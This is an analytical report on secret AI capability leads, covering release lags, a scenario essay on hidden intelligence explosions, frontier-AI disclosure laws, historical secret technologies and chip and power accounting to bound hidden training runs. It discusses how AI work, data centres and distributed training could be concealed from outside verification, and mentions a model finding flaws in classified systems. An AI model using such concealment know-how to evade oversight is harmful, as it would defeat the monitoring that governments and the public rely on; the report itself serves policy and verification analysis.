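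Some evidence suggests that internal models are already valuable in this way. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's claim that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither measures how fast its models improve. Writing code is only one part of AI research, and a faster programmer may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

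Six participants expected that companies would also limit releases to stop competitors from training on a model's outputs, or for related security reasons.

The America First Policy Institute adds that restricted releases are probably widening the gap between internal and external models. This is true for customers who have to wait while approved partners use a model. But everyone also learns from a restricted release that the model exists, and often what it can do, which reduces the information advantage that Shlegeris describes.

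The main reply is that keeping a model secret is expensive. Ten participants mentioned the companies' need for revenue and investment. One of them, a startup founder, argued that an AI company has to raise another $20 billion every year and cannot do so without showing growth. Holding back also achieves little if a competitor releases something equally good. Four participants thought companies would earn more by selling AI to experts in other fields than by keeping it for themselves, because AI developers know little about most of those fields. Three doubted that a company could protect its lead at all, since employees change jobs and competitors often make the same discovery independently.

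Seven participants expected governments to intervene if a company kept such a model to itself, and one imagined the FBI raiding the company's offices. Intervention might not help the public, though, because officials could demand access only for themselves.

Shlegeris accepts both sides of this argument but applies them to different periods. He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term because competition would now make it too risky for OpenAI to keep a leading model unreleased for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. The advantage could then grow if R&D feedback put one company so far ahead that it could delay releases without fear of losing customers.

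In the autumn 2026 releases, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous ECI record by 5 points, equivalent to about four months of average progress. That lead was evidently too small to make Anthropic stop selling its best general model. It is unknown whether a two-year lead would be large enough, because no company has had one since the current competition began.

### The case for a secret intelligence explosion

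An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which R&D feedback makes capabilities rise extremely fast. The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could go through one without the public noticing. Its author considers this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible" and concedes that companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones.

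A company might want secrecy because its competitors might speed up if they knew how far ahead it was, and foreign governments would try harder to steal its model. Its own government might also shut the project down or take it over. According to the essay, the company could keep the project secret because AI workers would replace most of the people on it. This answers the usual objection that a project of this size needs hundreds of people, and somebody would talk. A company can record everything an AI system does, erase its memory and keep it from contacting anyone outside. A small group of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers, while the rest of the staff knew little about the project.

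Funding for a secret project is harder to explain, because investors want to see products and users. The essay's main cost estimate is $10–100 billion, within a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have financed projects in the lower part of that range. Energy companies paid for the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could also keep selling weaker models to pay for the secret one. But private finance would probably not be enough if the cost is near the top of the range.

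Other objections are that developers may need data from customers to train powerful models, that foreign intelligence services would find out, and that everyone can see the data centres. On the last point, the author replies that the buildings would look the same whether they served customers or ran secret research. Outsiders might notice that a company had far more chips than its products needed, but they could be sure only if they knew how much computing those products use.

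The essay's author expected people to dismiss such a claim from a whistleblower as hype, but became somewhat more optimistic after a commenter replied that an employee could take internal documents or records of the model's work as evidence. Another commenter doubted the premise. They expected steady acceleration instead of a sudden jump, and competition from cheap models that are nearly as good. The author answered that if models improved faster but the company released them no more often, steady progress inside the company would look sudden from outside.

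The scenario is most convincing over a few months. A company might hide rapid progress for that long, particularly if it kept selling ordinary products, but to keep the secret this way it would first need AI that could replace most of its researchers. The argument therefore doesn't support the idea that a company has already been hiding such progress for decades.

### What developers must disclose

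Laws on frontier AI could replace some of this guesswork with facts, but existing laws mostly require disclosures about risks. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

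These summaries are confidential, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, which the law calls deployment. It can use a model internally for a year without publishing anything about that model's abilities. Kwon and Casper add that the law requires developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company but does not define the word. They also say that officials have no independent way to check the summaries.

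The California law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could make it harder for a company to keep an intelligence explosion secret. But according to Kwon and Casper, it covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who merely noticed that the internal model was far better than the public one might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), both laws provide for quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with the state, so officials will know which companies the law covers.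 According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version doesn't require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to a system that a company puts into service for its own use, which seems to include internal deployment. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that exemption for a model that does AI research. Kwon and Casper think the claim should fail if the purpose of the research is to build commercial products.

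The EU's Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, is more specific. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that this information is part of a detailed report that a company must submit only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

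US Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, concerns cyber capabilities and is voluntary for developers. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified test and to arrange access to models that exceed a threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the partners did, so under this schedule the government would have received it at least 12 days after the staff.

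The 30 days never begin for a model that the company does not plan to release to anyone. The order allows developers to ask whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, but the America First Policy Institute notes that it is unclear whether this includes access or testing. The institute sees a similar gap in the June export controls on Anthropic. According to a reportedly leaked letter, the controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not cover their successors, and some reports suggested that a successor finished training later that month. Foreign employees barred from Mythos 5 might therefore have been free to use a better model.

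None of these rules requires a company to publish the scores of its internal models, or the date on which one first reached a given level. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report results on tests of AI research ability after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. They also propose that developers describe how their internal models differ in ability from the public ones. Such reports would provide the dated scores that are missing from current estimates of the release lag. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these figures could reveal a company's plans or push competitors to go faster, and suggest giving the sensitive parts only to regulators and auditors.

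The rules reveal least about a company that sells nothing. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. The institute says the US government has "no visibility" into the company's work. A company without products is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so California would not require the three-monthly summaries from it even if it trained a model above the computing threshold. It would have to report a serious safety incident, but it would not have to publish a report on the model until it gave a third party access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the disclosures these laws require whether Safe Superintelligence has an excellent model that it prefers to keep or nothing good enough to sell.

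## Past cases of secret technical leads

Current disclosure rules leave open how far ahead a secret AI project could be, but governments and companies have revealed several older technologies that they once hid. In these cases, the *lead* is the time from a secret achievement until somebody outside the programme has an equivalent. The *secret*, which is easy to confuse with the lead, is the time from the achievement until its disclosure. A British intelligence agency invented a famous encryption method in 1973, and the public learned of this in 1997, so the secret lasted 24 years. The lead lasted about four years, because outsiders published almost the same method in 1977, and after that the agency was hiding only the fact that it had been first.

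In the table, the outside equivalent of a cryptographic method is an open publication. Ordinary customers cannot buy atomic bombs or stealth fighters, so the table compares those with another country's versions. They are therefore a less direct guide to AI's release lag.

| Technology | Secret achievement | Outside equivalent | Disclosure | Lead | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6.4 years | 28 years |
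| RSA encryption method | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3.4 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaking method | By 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | About 16 years | About 20 years |
| Corona spy satellites | August 1960 | Soviet, April 1962; civilian, February 1986 | February 1995 | 1.7 years; 25.5 years | 34.5 years |
| F-117 stealth fighter | June 1981 | Russian, January 2010 | November 1988 | 28.6 years | 7.4 years |
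| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet, August 1949 | August 1945 | 4.1 years | 3 weeks from the first test |

### Public-key cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message using a key. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient had to share a secret key in advance, so armed forces needed to make and deliver enormous numbers of keys. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving the recipient two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

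James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls believing, like everyone else, that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract that noise, which only the receiver knew. Ellis realised that written messages might work the same way if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that such a system could exist, but his proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build.

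Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ about six weeks earlier, found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls working out its basis at home in one evening. The private key is a pair of prime numbers, and the public key is their product, *N*. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from *N* if they are large enough. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N* and transmits the remainder after dividing by *N*.

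In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the same method with a freely chosen power in place of *N*. Their version became known as RSA, after their initials. Ellis calls the differences superficial. An official history by the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, puts the secret discovery five years before RSA, but Cocks's paper is dated 20 November 1973, less than three and a half years before.

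Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper sees the numbers they exchange. He described a related scheme in *NON-SECRET ENCRYPTION USING A FINITE FIELD* (January 1974). According to Ellis, Williamson thought of the simplest version long before he wrote it up in August 1976. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published essentially that version in November 1976. Going by the dates on the papers, GCHQ's lead for this version was three months.

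The lead also had little practical value at the time. GCHQ considered using Cocks's method but decided it was too expensive, because it would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. The NSA knew about the idea but still had doubts in 1981, when it warned in training lectures that keys would need about 1,000 bits, that one transmission error would make a whole message unreadable, and that an impostor could supply a key of their own. Outsiders also had ideas that the agencies lacked. Ellis says that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the first published scheme based on the "knapsack problem", though its security proved weak.

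Most of the evidence that GCHQ was first comes from the agencies themselves, but some of it dates from before they wanted public credit. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* cites an internal NSA memo from October 1976 that attributes the idea behind Diffie and Hellman's method to Williamson's 1974 paper and concludes that the idea is no longer secret. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts accept GCHQ's claims.

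GCHQ disclosed its early public-key work in 1997 because Cocks was about to give a talk on a new public-key idea, and his employers expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the early versions. The lead would have been the same if the agency had disclosed the work years earlier or a decade later.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest of the cryptography leads described here belonged partly to a private company, IBM. Around 1974, a team there designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which scrambles a message in 16 rounds using a 56-bit key. The US government adopted DES in 1977, and banks used it widely. In differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking such ciphers, the attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a known way and looks for patterns in how the results differ.

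The method works because the same key encrypts both messages in a pair, so the key's immediate effect cancels out when the attacker compares them. Some differences are then much more likely than others. For example, in one of the small tables that DES uses for scrambling, a certain input difference can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those eight occurs a quarter of the time. By following the most likely differences from round to round, the attacker can eventually work out the key.

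Coppersmith, a member of IBM's DES team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret. Publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, reducing the United States' advantage over other countries.

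In 1988 an outside researcher, Bert den Boer, used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir 1990) then showed that versions of DES with up to 15 rounds could be broken with less work than trying every key. Biham and Shamir later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but it needed about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. IBM's lead was therefore about 16 years. The NSA's may have been longer, if it knew the method before IBM did.

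The DES algorithm was public, and researchers worked out several of the hidden design rules from it. Many people correctly suspected that IBM and the NSA were hiding something, but they thought it was a deliberate weakness rather than the reason for the cipher's strength.

### Spy satellites, stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb

Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and sent the film back to Earth in capsules. According to the *Historical Imagery Declassification Fact Sheet*, the programme first recovered a capsule on its 13th attempt, on 12 August 1960, and took its first pictures from space six days later. The last Corona satellite flew in 1972. The US government declassified the programme in February 1995 (Ruffner, *CORONA*, 1995).

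Of the cases here, Corona best supports the belief that governments are decades ahead of the public. Its first pictures could show objects roughly 8 to 12 metres across. Civilian customers could not buy similarly sharp satellite pictures until after the French satellite SPOT 1 launched in 1986. Corona was therefore 25 years ahead of civilian customers, but it was less than two years ahead of the Soviet Union, which had a working spy satellite by April 1962.

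Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that reflect little of a radar's signal back to it. Lockheed's experimental stealth aircraft, Have Blue, first flew on 1 December 1977, according to Ponder, in *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*. A year later, the US Air Force decided to develop a full-size fighter, the F-117. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) reports that the F-117 flew in June 1981, 31 months after that decision. The Pentagon admitted in November 1988 that the aircraft existed. By then it had bought 52, and three had crashed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Ends Long Silence on Stealth Fighter* (1988).

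The United States kept its lead in stealth fighters for two decades after the existence of such aircraft stopped being secret. Russia's Su-57 first flew in January 2010 and China's J-20 a year later. Secrecy therefore cannot explain most of this lead. The cost of developing a stealth fighter and the experience needed to build one are more likely reasons. An AI company could similarly stay ahead of competitors who know exactly what its model can do, if they lack the chips to train an equivalent.

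The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The American public learned of the bomb only after the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. But Soviet intelligence already had sources inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of that design. The case suggests that a large AI project might keep its work from the public for a few years and still fail to keep it from a determined foreign government.

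### Conditions for a long lead

Cocks's lead lasted little more than three years and IBM's about 16, though both were in cryptography and began within about a year of each other. Demand plausibly explains the difference. According to the NSA's 1981 lectures, the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography by the early 1950s. This ended around 1970, when American companies began to see a market for encryption among banks, oil companies and foreign governments. So Cocks made his discovery just as outsiders were gaining a reason to make the same one. Codebreaking still had few customers besides governments, and industry was usually not interested in publishing research on it, according to the lectures.

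Most demand for AI is commercial. Companies build the leading general models for paying customers, including government agencies. A long government lead is more plausible in work that few private buyers want, such as breaking into foreign military networks.

Small teams also make secrets easier to keep. Cocks worked out his encryption method alone in one evening, and Coppersmith names only ten developers of DES, plus several consultants. A handful of people could keep some AI secrets, such as a better training method or, before DeepMind published them, the Chinchilla scaling laws. But training a leading model and running it at large scale take many more people, at least until AI can replace most of them.

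The NSA also learned in the 1970s how hard it is to stay ahead of open research. It had reviewed Rivest's application for government research funding but, according to its official history, found the wording so general that it did not notice the threat. The government then helped pay for the research that ended the secret. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing cryptographic papers might break export rules. The press found out where he worked, and Congress held hearings. The agency also drafted a law to restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, but the proposal failed. It eventually settled for a voluntary review of papers before publication, and the reviewers asked for very few changes.

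Cryptography was a tiny academic subject when this happened. AI has many thousands of researchers, several companies competing for customers, and open-weight developers only months behind the best closed models. A secret programme with a ten-year lead would have to be far more productive than all of them together, even though it could use whatever they published. Even a lead only as long as Cocks's would be about 48 ECI points at the recent pace of 14 points a year, roughly six times the difference between o1 and GPT-5.

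Finally, a project is easier to hide if it needs few things that outsiders can see. A new encryption method needs little more than paper. The F-117 flew at night from a remote part of Nevada. Corona needed rocket launches, which nobody could hide, so the US Air Force presented them as part of a scientific programme called Discoverer. A secret AI programme would resemble Corona, because outsiders could see its chips and electricity supply even if their purpose was secret.

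### Secrets that are still secret

Like the release records, this list can include only disclosed cases, which probably biases it towards short leads. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only when keeping it has no further benefit. Coppersmith explained IBM's method four years after outsiders had published it, and GCHQ waited 20 years. If an agency had found an even better method in 1974 that nobody outside has yet rediscovered, it would have good reason to keep it secret. The declassified version of the NSA's official history still has a passage blacked out in its account of Hellman and Diffie.

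Official denials also reveal little about what an agency can do. In the NSA's 1981 lectures, the lecturer says that the agency was not breaking DES. On whether it could, he says he doesn't know and wouldn't say if he did. Either answer would help opponents, since "no" would reveal an upper limit on the agency's abilities and "yes" a lower one. An intelligence agency that refuses to discuss its AI may be following the same rule, whether its systems are years ahead of the public's or behind them.

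There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people write histories of secret programmes that succeeded, and rarely of those that fell behind commercial technology. The American government had the best cryptographers in the country, but according to the 1981 lectures, most military telephone and radio conversations, and almost all those of civilian agencies, still had no encryption, partly because secure government equipment took so long to produce. The lecturer thought that cheaper commercial devices might fill the gap, even if they were less secure.

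Because of these biases, one cannot use the known cases to calculate how often secret programmes achieve leads of a given length. People who hold a secret may also not know how far ahead they are. Cocks learned about RSA from a copy of *Scientific American* that he happened to read. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler, whom Bomgardner quotes, worried that outsiders would spread ideas formerly "known (as we suppose) only to us".

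## Chips, power and budgets as evidence of a classified programme

US intelligence agencies spent much of 2026 trying to get AI that companies had already built. They would have had less need for it if the government owned a better general system. This doesn't rule out such a system, because one agency could be hiding it from the others. But training it would take chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, and outsiders can count some of these well enough to put a rough limit on the size of a secret programme.

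### The agencies' shortage of chips

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

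The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which use a lot of power and require liquid cooling. Classified networks never connect to the internet, so agencies cannot use them to send questions to OpenAI's servers. A supplier has to install the model in a separate, secure data centre, and the agencies mostly use ones run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to equip these sites for the new chips, so the CIA, the NSA and others had trouble testing or using the latest ChatGPT models for classified work. They could run some tasks on unclassified networks, at the risk of exposing secrets.

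The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. The White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos anyway, partly because it could run on older chips.

The article relies on unnamed current and former officials, and people who want a larger budget have a reason to describe a shortage as severe. A White House spokesman dismissed the claims as unverified. But earlier events fit the officials' account. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that Microsoft first offered GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024. That was almost 14 months after GPT-4's public release, and the government still had to accredit the product. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports that even on unclassified systems, federal customers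 got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, a month after the public.

The $9 billion is a large sum for the agencies but small for a programme meant to overtake the companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that an H100 performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar it costs. At that price, $9 billion would buy about 200,000 H100s if none of it went on buildings or cooling. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar. An agency could train a sizeable model on such a cluster, but the officials said they wanted the chips to run the companies' models.

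### Company models in government hands

*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that Anthropic said in June 2024 it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with many other suppliers. It announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) adds that some of the eight did not yet have formal contracts. Nvidia's agreement covered its Nemotron models and not its chips, so it would not have relieved the chip shortage.

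Suppliers have since offered additional secure computing capacity. AWS announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). In July, CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI companies, agreed with the defence contractor Leidos to run its AI cloud inside sealed government facilities. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes security clearance, more than chips, as the main obstacle to that plan.

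The NSA has gone to considerable trouble to use Anthropic's AI, even though its history in cryptography makes it the agency one would most expect to have a secret AI of its own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's blacklist. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed its own engineers inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive cyber operations. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

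In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that he did not say which models the agency already used or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. He said that the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades and that the newer models' abilities had made the difference.

Intelligence agencies ran a more revealing test, using Mythos against the government's own classified systems. An unnamed official said that it found vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), he attributed this claim to the head of the NSA. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified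 US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official claimed only that Mythos had found flaws, which is different from exploiting them.

Even the weaker claim is evidence against a superior government model. An agency that already had a better tool for finding flaws would probably have used it on its own networks and fixed what it found. But it might have kept the tool for attacking foreign networks, or been slow to fix the flaws, so the evidence is moderate.

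Government testing can still give officials access and information that the public lacks. By May 2026 CAISI, the American testing body, had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that under the June executive order, companies can refuse to give early access but cannot refuse the NSA's classified test of cyber abilities. The NSA need not tell companies the result, so it may know things about a company's model that the company does not.

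Officials may also get versions of AI models that refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a tool would still be OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would have it too.

Other governments have turned to the companies too. British intelligence has access to Mythos through the UK's AI testing institute, according to Axios. India's cybersecurity agency also got access, but it limited its experiments to small datasets because the model runs on servers outside its control. The Indian Express cites an official who described concern about exposing sensitive data. A government with a comparable model on its own computers would not have that problem.

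### The claim of a three-year lead over ChatGPT

A May 2024 headline appears to support the opposite view. According to the headline, US intelligence used generative AI, which produces new text or images, three years before ChatGPT. The claim concerns Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against Chinese trafficking in fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The Defense Intelligence Agency hired Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, to search mostly internet and dark-web data for suspicious businesses and people.

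Bajak reports that the operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. Those results came largely from finding connections in the data. The generative part of the system wrote summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases, which saved many hours of work.

The three years run from this use to the launch of ChatGPT, and do not measure how long the government had an equally capable system. Generative language models were already public in 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2, and nothing in the account suggests that Rhombus's software could hold a general conversation or write programs. Rhombus was also a private company working with unclassified data. By 2024, thousands of intelligence analysts were using a CIA system called Osiris, which ran on models from several commercial providers. The CIA's chief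 technology officer said the agency was trying all the major models because they kept overtaking one another.

### Counting the chips

Only a few companies can make the chips a secret programme would need. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. A government would therefore have to buy or take its chips from a supply chain that others can watch.

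In a study of how countries could enforce an agreement to limit AI development, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how much computing capacity could escape notice. They started from Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

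The figure of one million is a judgement, since they do not show how many of the 4.5 million chips they expect to trace, or how. It is also an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, so it doesn't imply that anyone has hidden that many. Many untraced chips are probably in ordinary companies and universities that nobody has asked about them.

Ownership records also don't show who is using the chips. AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular data centre are sometimes secret, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. AWS could in principle be listed as the owner of chips that an intelligence agency was using to train a model. But a cloud company that diverted hundreds of thousands of chips would have to turn away paying customers during a shortage, and many of its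 staff would know where the chips had gone.

### Finding the buildings and the people

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts (MW) operators generally remove that heat with rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. This limit comes from a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

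A 1,000-chip site has the sort of chillers a hospital or hotel might use, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The detection limit also depends on chip efficiency. Berg and Ho assume that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by 40% a year. If so, a 10 MW site will hold more computing capacity each year while looking the same from above.

Satellite images also don't show the chips inside a building or what is happening there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with company announcements for sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match the visible construction. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling fans, and says the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate. Its catalogue of sites covered only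 about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, partly because it concentrated on the largest ones.

A secret data centre could also be hidden among many legitimate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Cryptocurrency miners have similar power needs, and 137 of their sites have been identified in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten think a disguised government facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

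A government could instead split the work between many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed training methods may let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. At that size, a million chips would need 200 sites. Each site would be hard to spot, but the programme would have to connect and staff all of them. Because of distributed training, Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than looking for secret buildings.

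Staff numbers are harder to estimate than chips or power use, but Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to be effective ways of checking on AI projects. A programme competing with OpenAI or Anthropic would need people with rare experience of training large models, most of whom work for companies that publish research and compete to hire them. A few could move into secret work without much comment, but the departure of several hundred would be difficult to explain to their former colleagues. The NSA reportedly needed help from Anthropic's engineers to use Mythos, which suggests that it was short of this experience, although deploying a model in a secure network is different work from training one.

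### The largest training run that could be hidden

The formula given earlier for training compute also applies to a hidden cluster. A million H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed for 100 days would perform:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The table gives the same calculation for smaller clusters. The comparisons use Berg and Ho's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Every 1,000 chips need about 1 MW of power.

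| H100s | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Compared with known models | Power | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | A sixth of GPT-4 | 1 MW | Good, since the site resembles ordinary buildings |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 times GPT-4 | 10 MW | Possible with active concealment |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Slightly less than Grok 3 | 100 MW | Small, but not zero |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | Nearly 9 times Grok 3 | 1,000 MW | Very small in one place; would use every unaccounted chip |

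Grok 3 had the largest training run that Berg and Ho knew of in July 2025. Companies have since trained much better models, but they seldom publish how much compute they used, so the size of the largest run today is uncertain. Berg and Ho say that training compute has recently grown fourfold each year. If growth continued at that rate for the 21 months from Grok 3's release to November 2026, the largest run would now be about 11 times the size of Grok 3's, or 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

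On this estimate, a government that had secretly gathered every unaccounted-for chip could use them all to train one model with almost as much compute as the leading company. With 100,000 chips, it would have about a thirteenth as much as the company and be nearly two years behind on compute. It could train for longer, or use less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of the chips, but the companies can do the same.

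Chip accounting alone cannot exclude a hidden programme that is slightly ahead. If one government owned all 3.36 million chips outside China without a traced owner, it could perform 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the estimate for the leading company. Such a programme is unlikely because a single government would have to own most of the untraced chips without leaving other evidence, while its own agencies complained of a shortage. A million H100s would cost about $45 billion at Berg and Ho's price, five times what the US agencies requested. That request was secret, yet newspapers reported it before Congress had approved it.

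A government's ten-year lead, by contrast, would have to come almost entirely from better methods. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases about a millionfold in ten years, far beyond what all the chips in the world could supply. Outsiders cannot rule out such a lead by counting chips, but the programme's research would have to outdo the whole field's open research.

### What an open national project could achieve

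Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power the US government could assemble if it made AI a national priority. They assumed it would combine the private sector's resources and spend a similar share of national income to the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo programme (0.8%) at their peaks. Today that would be about $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

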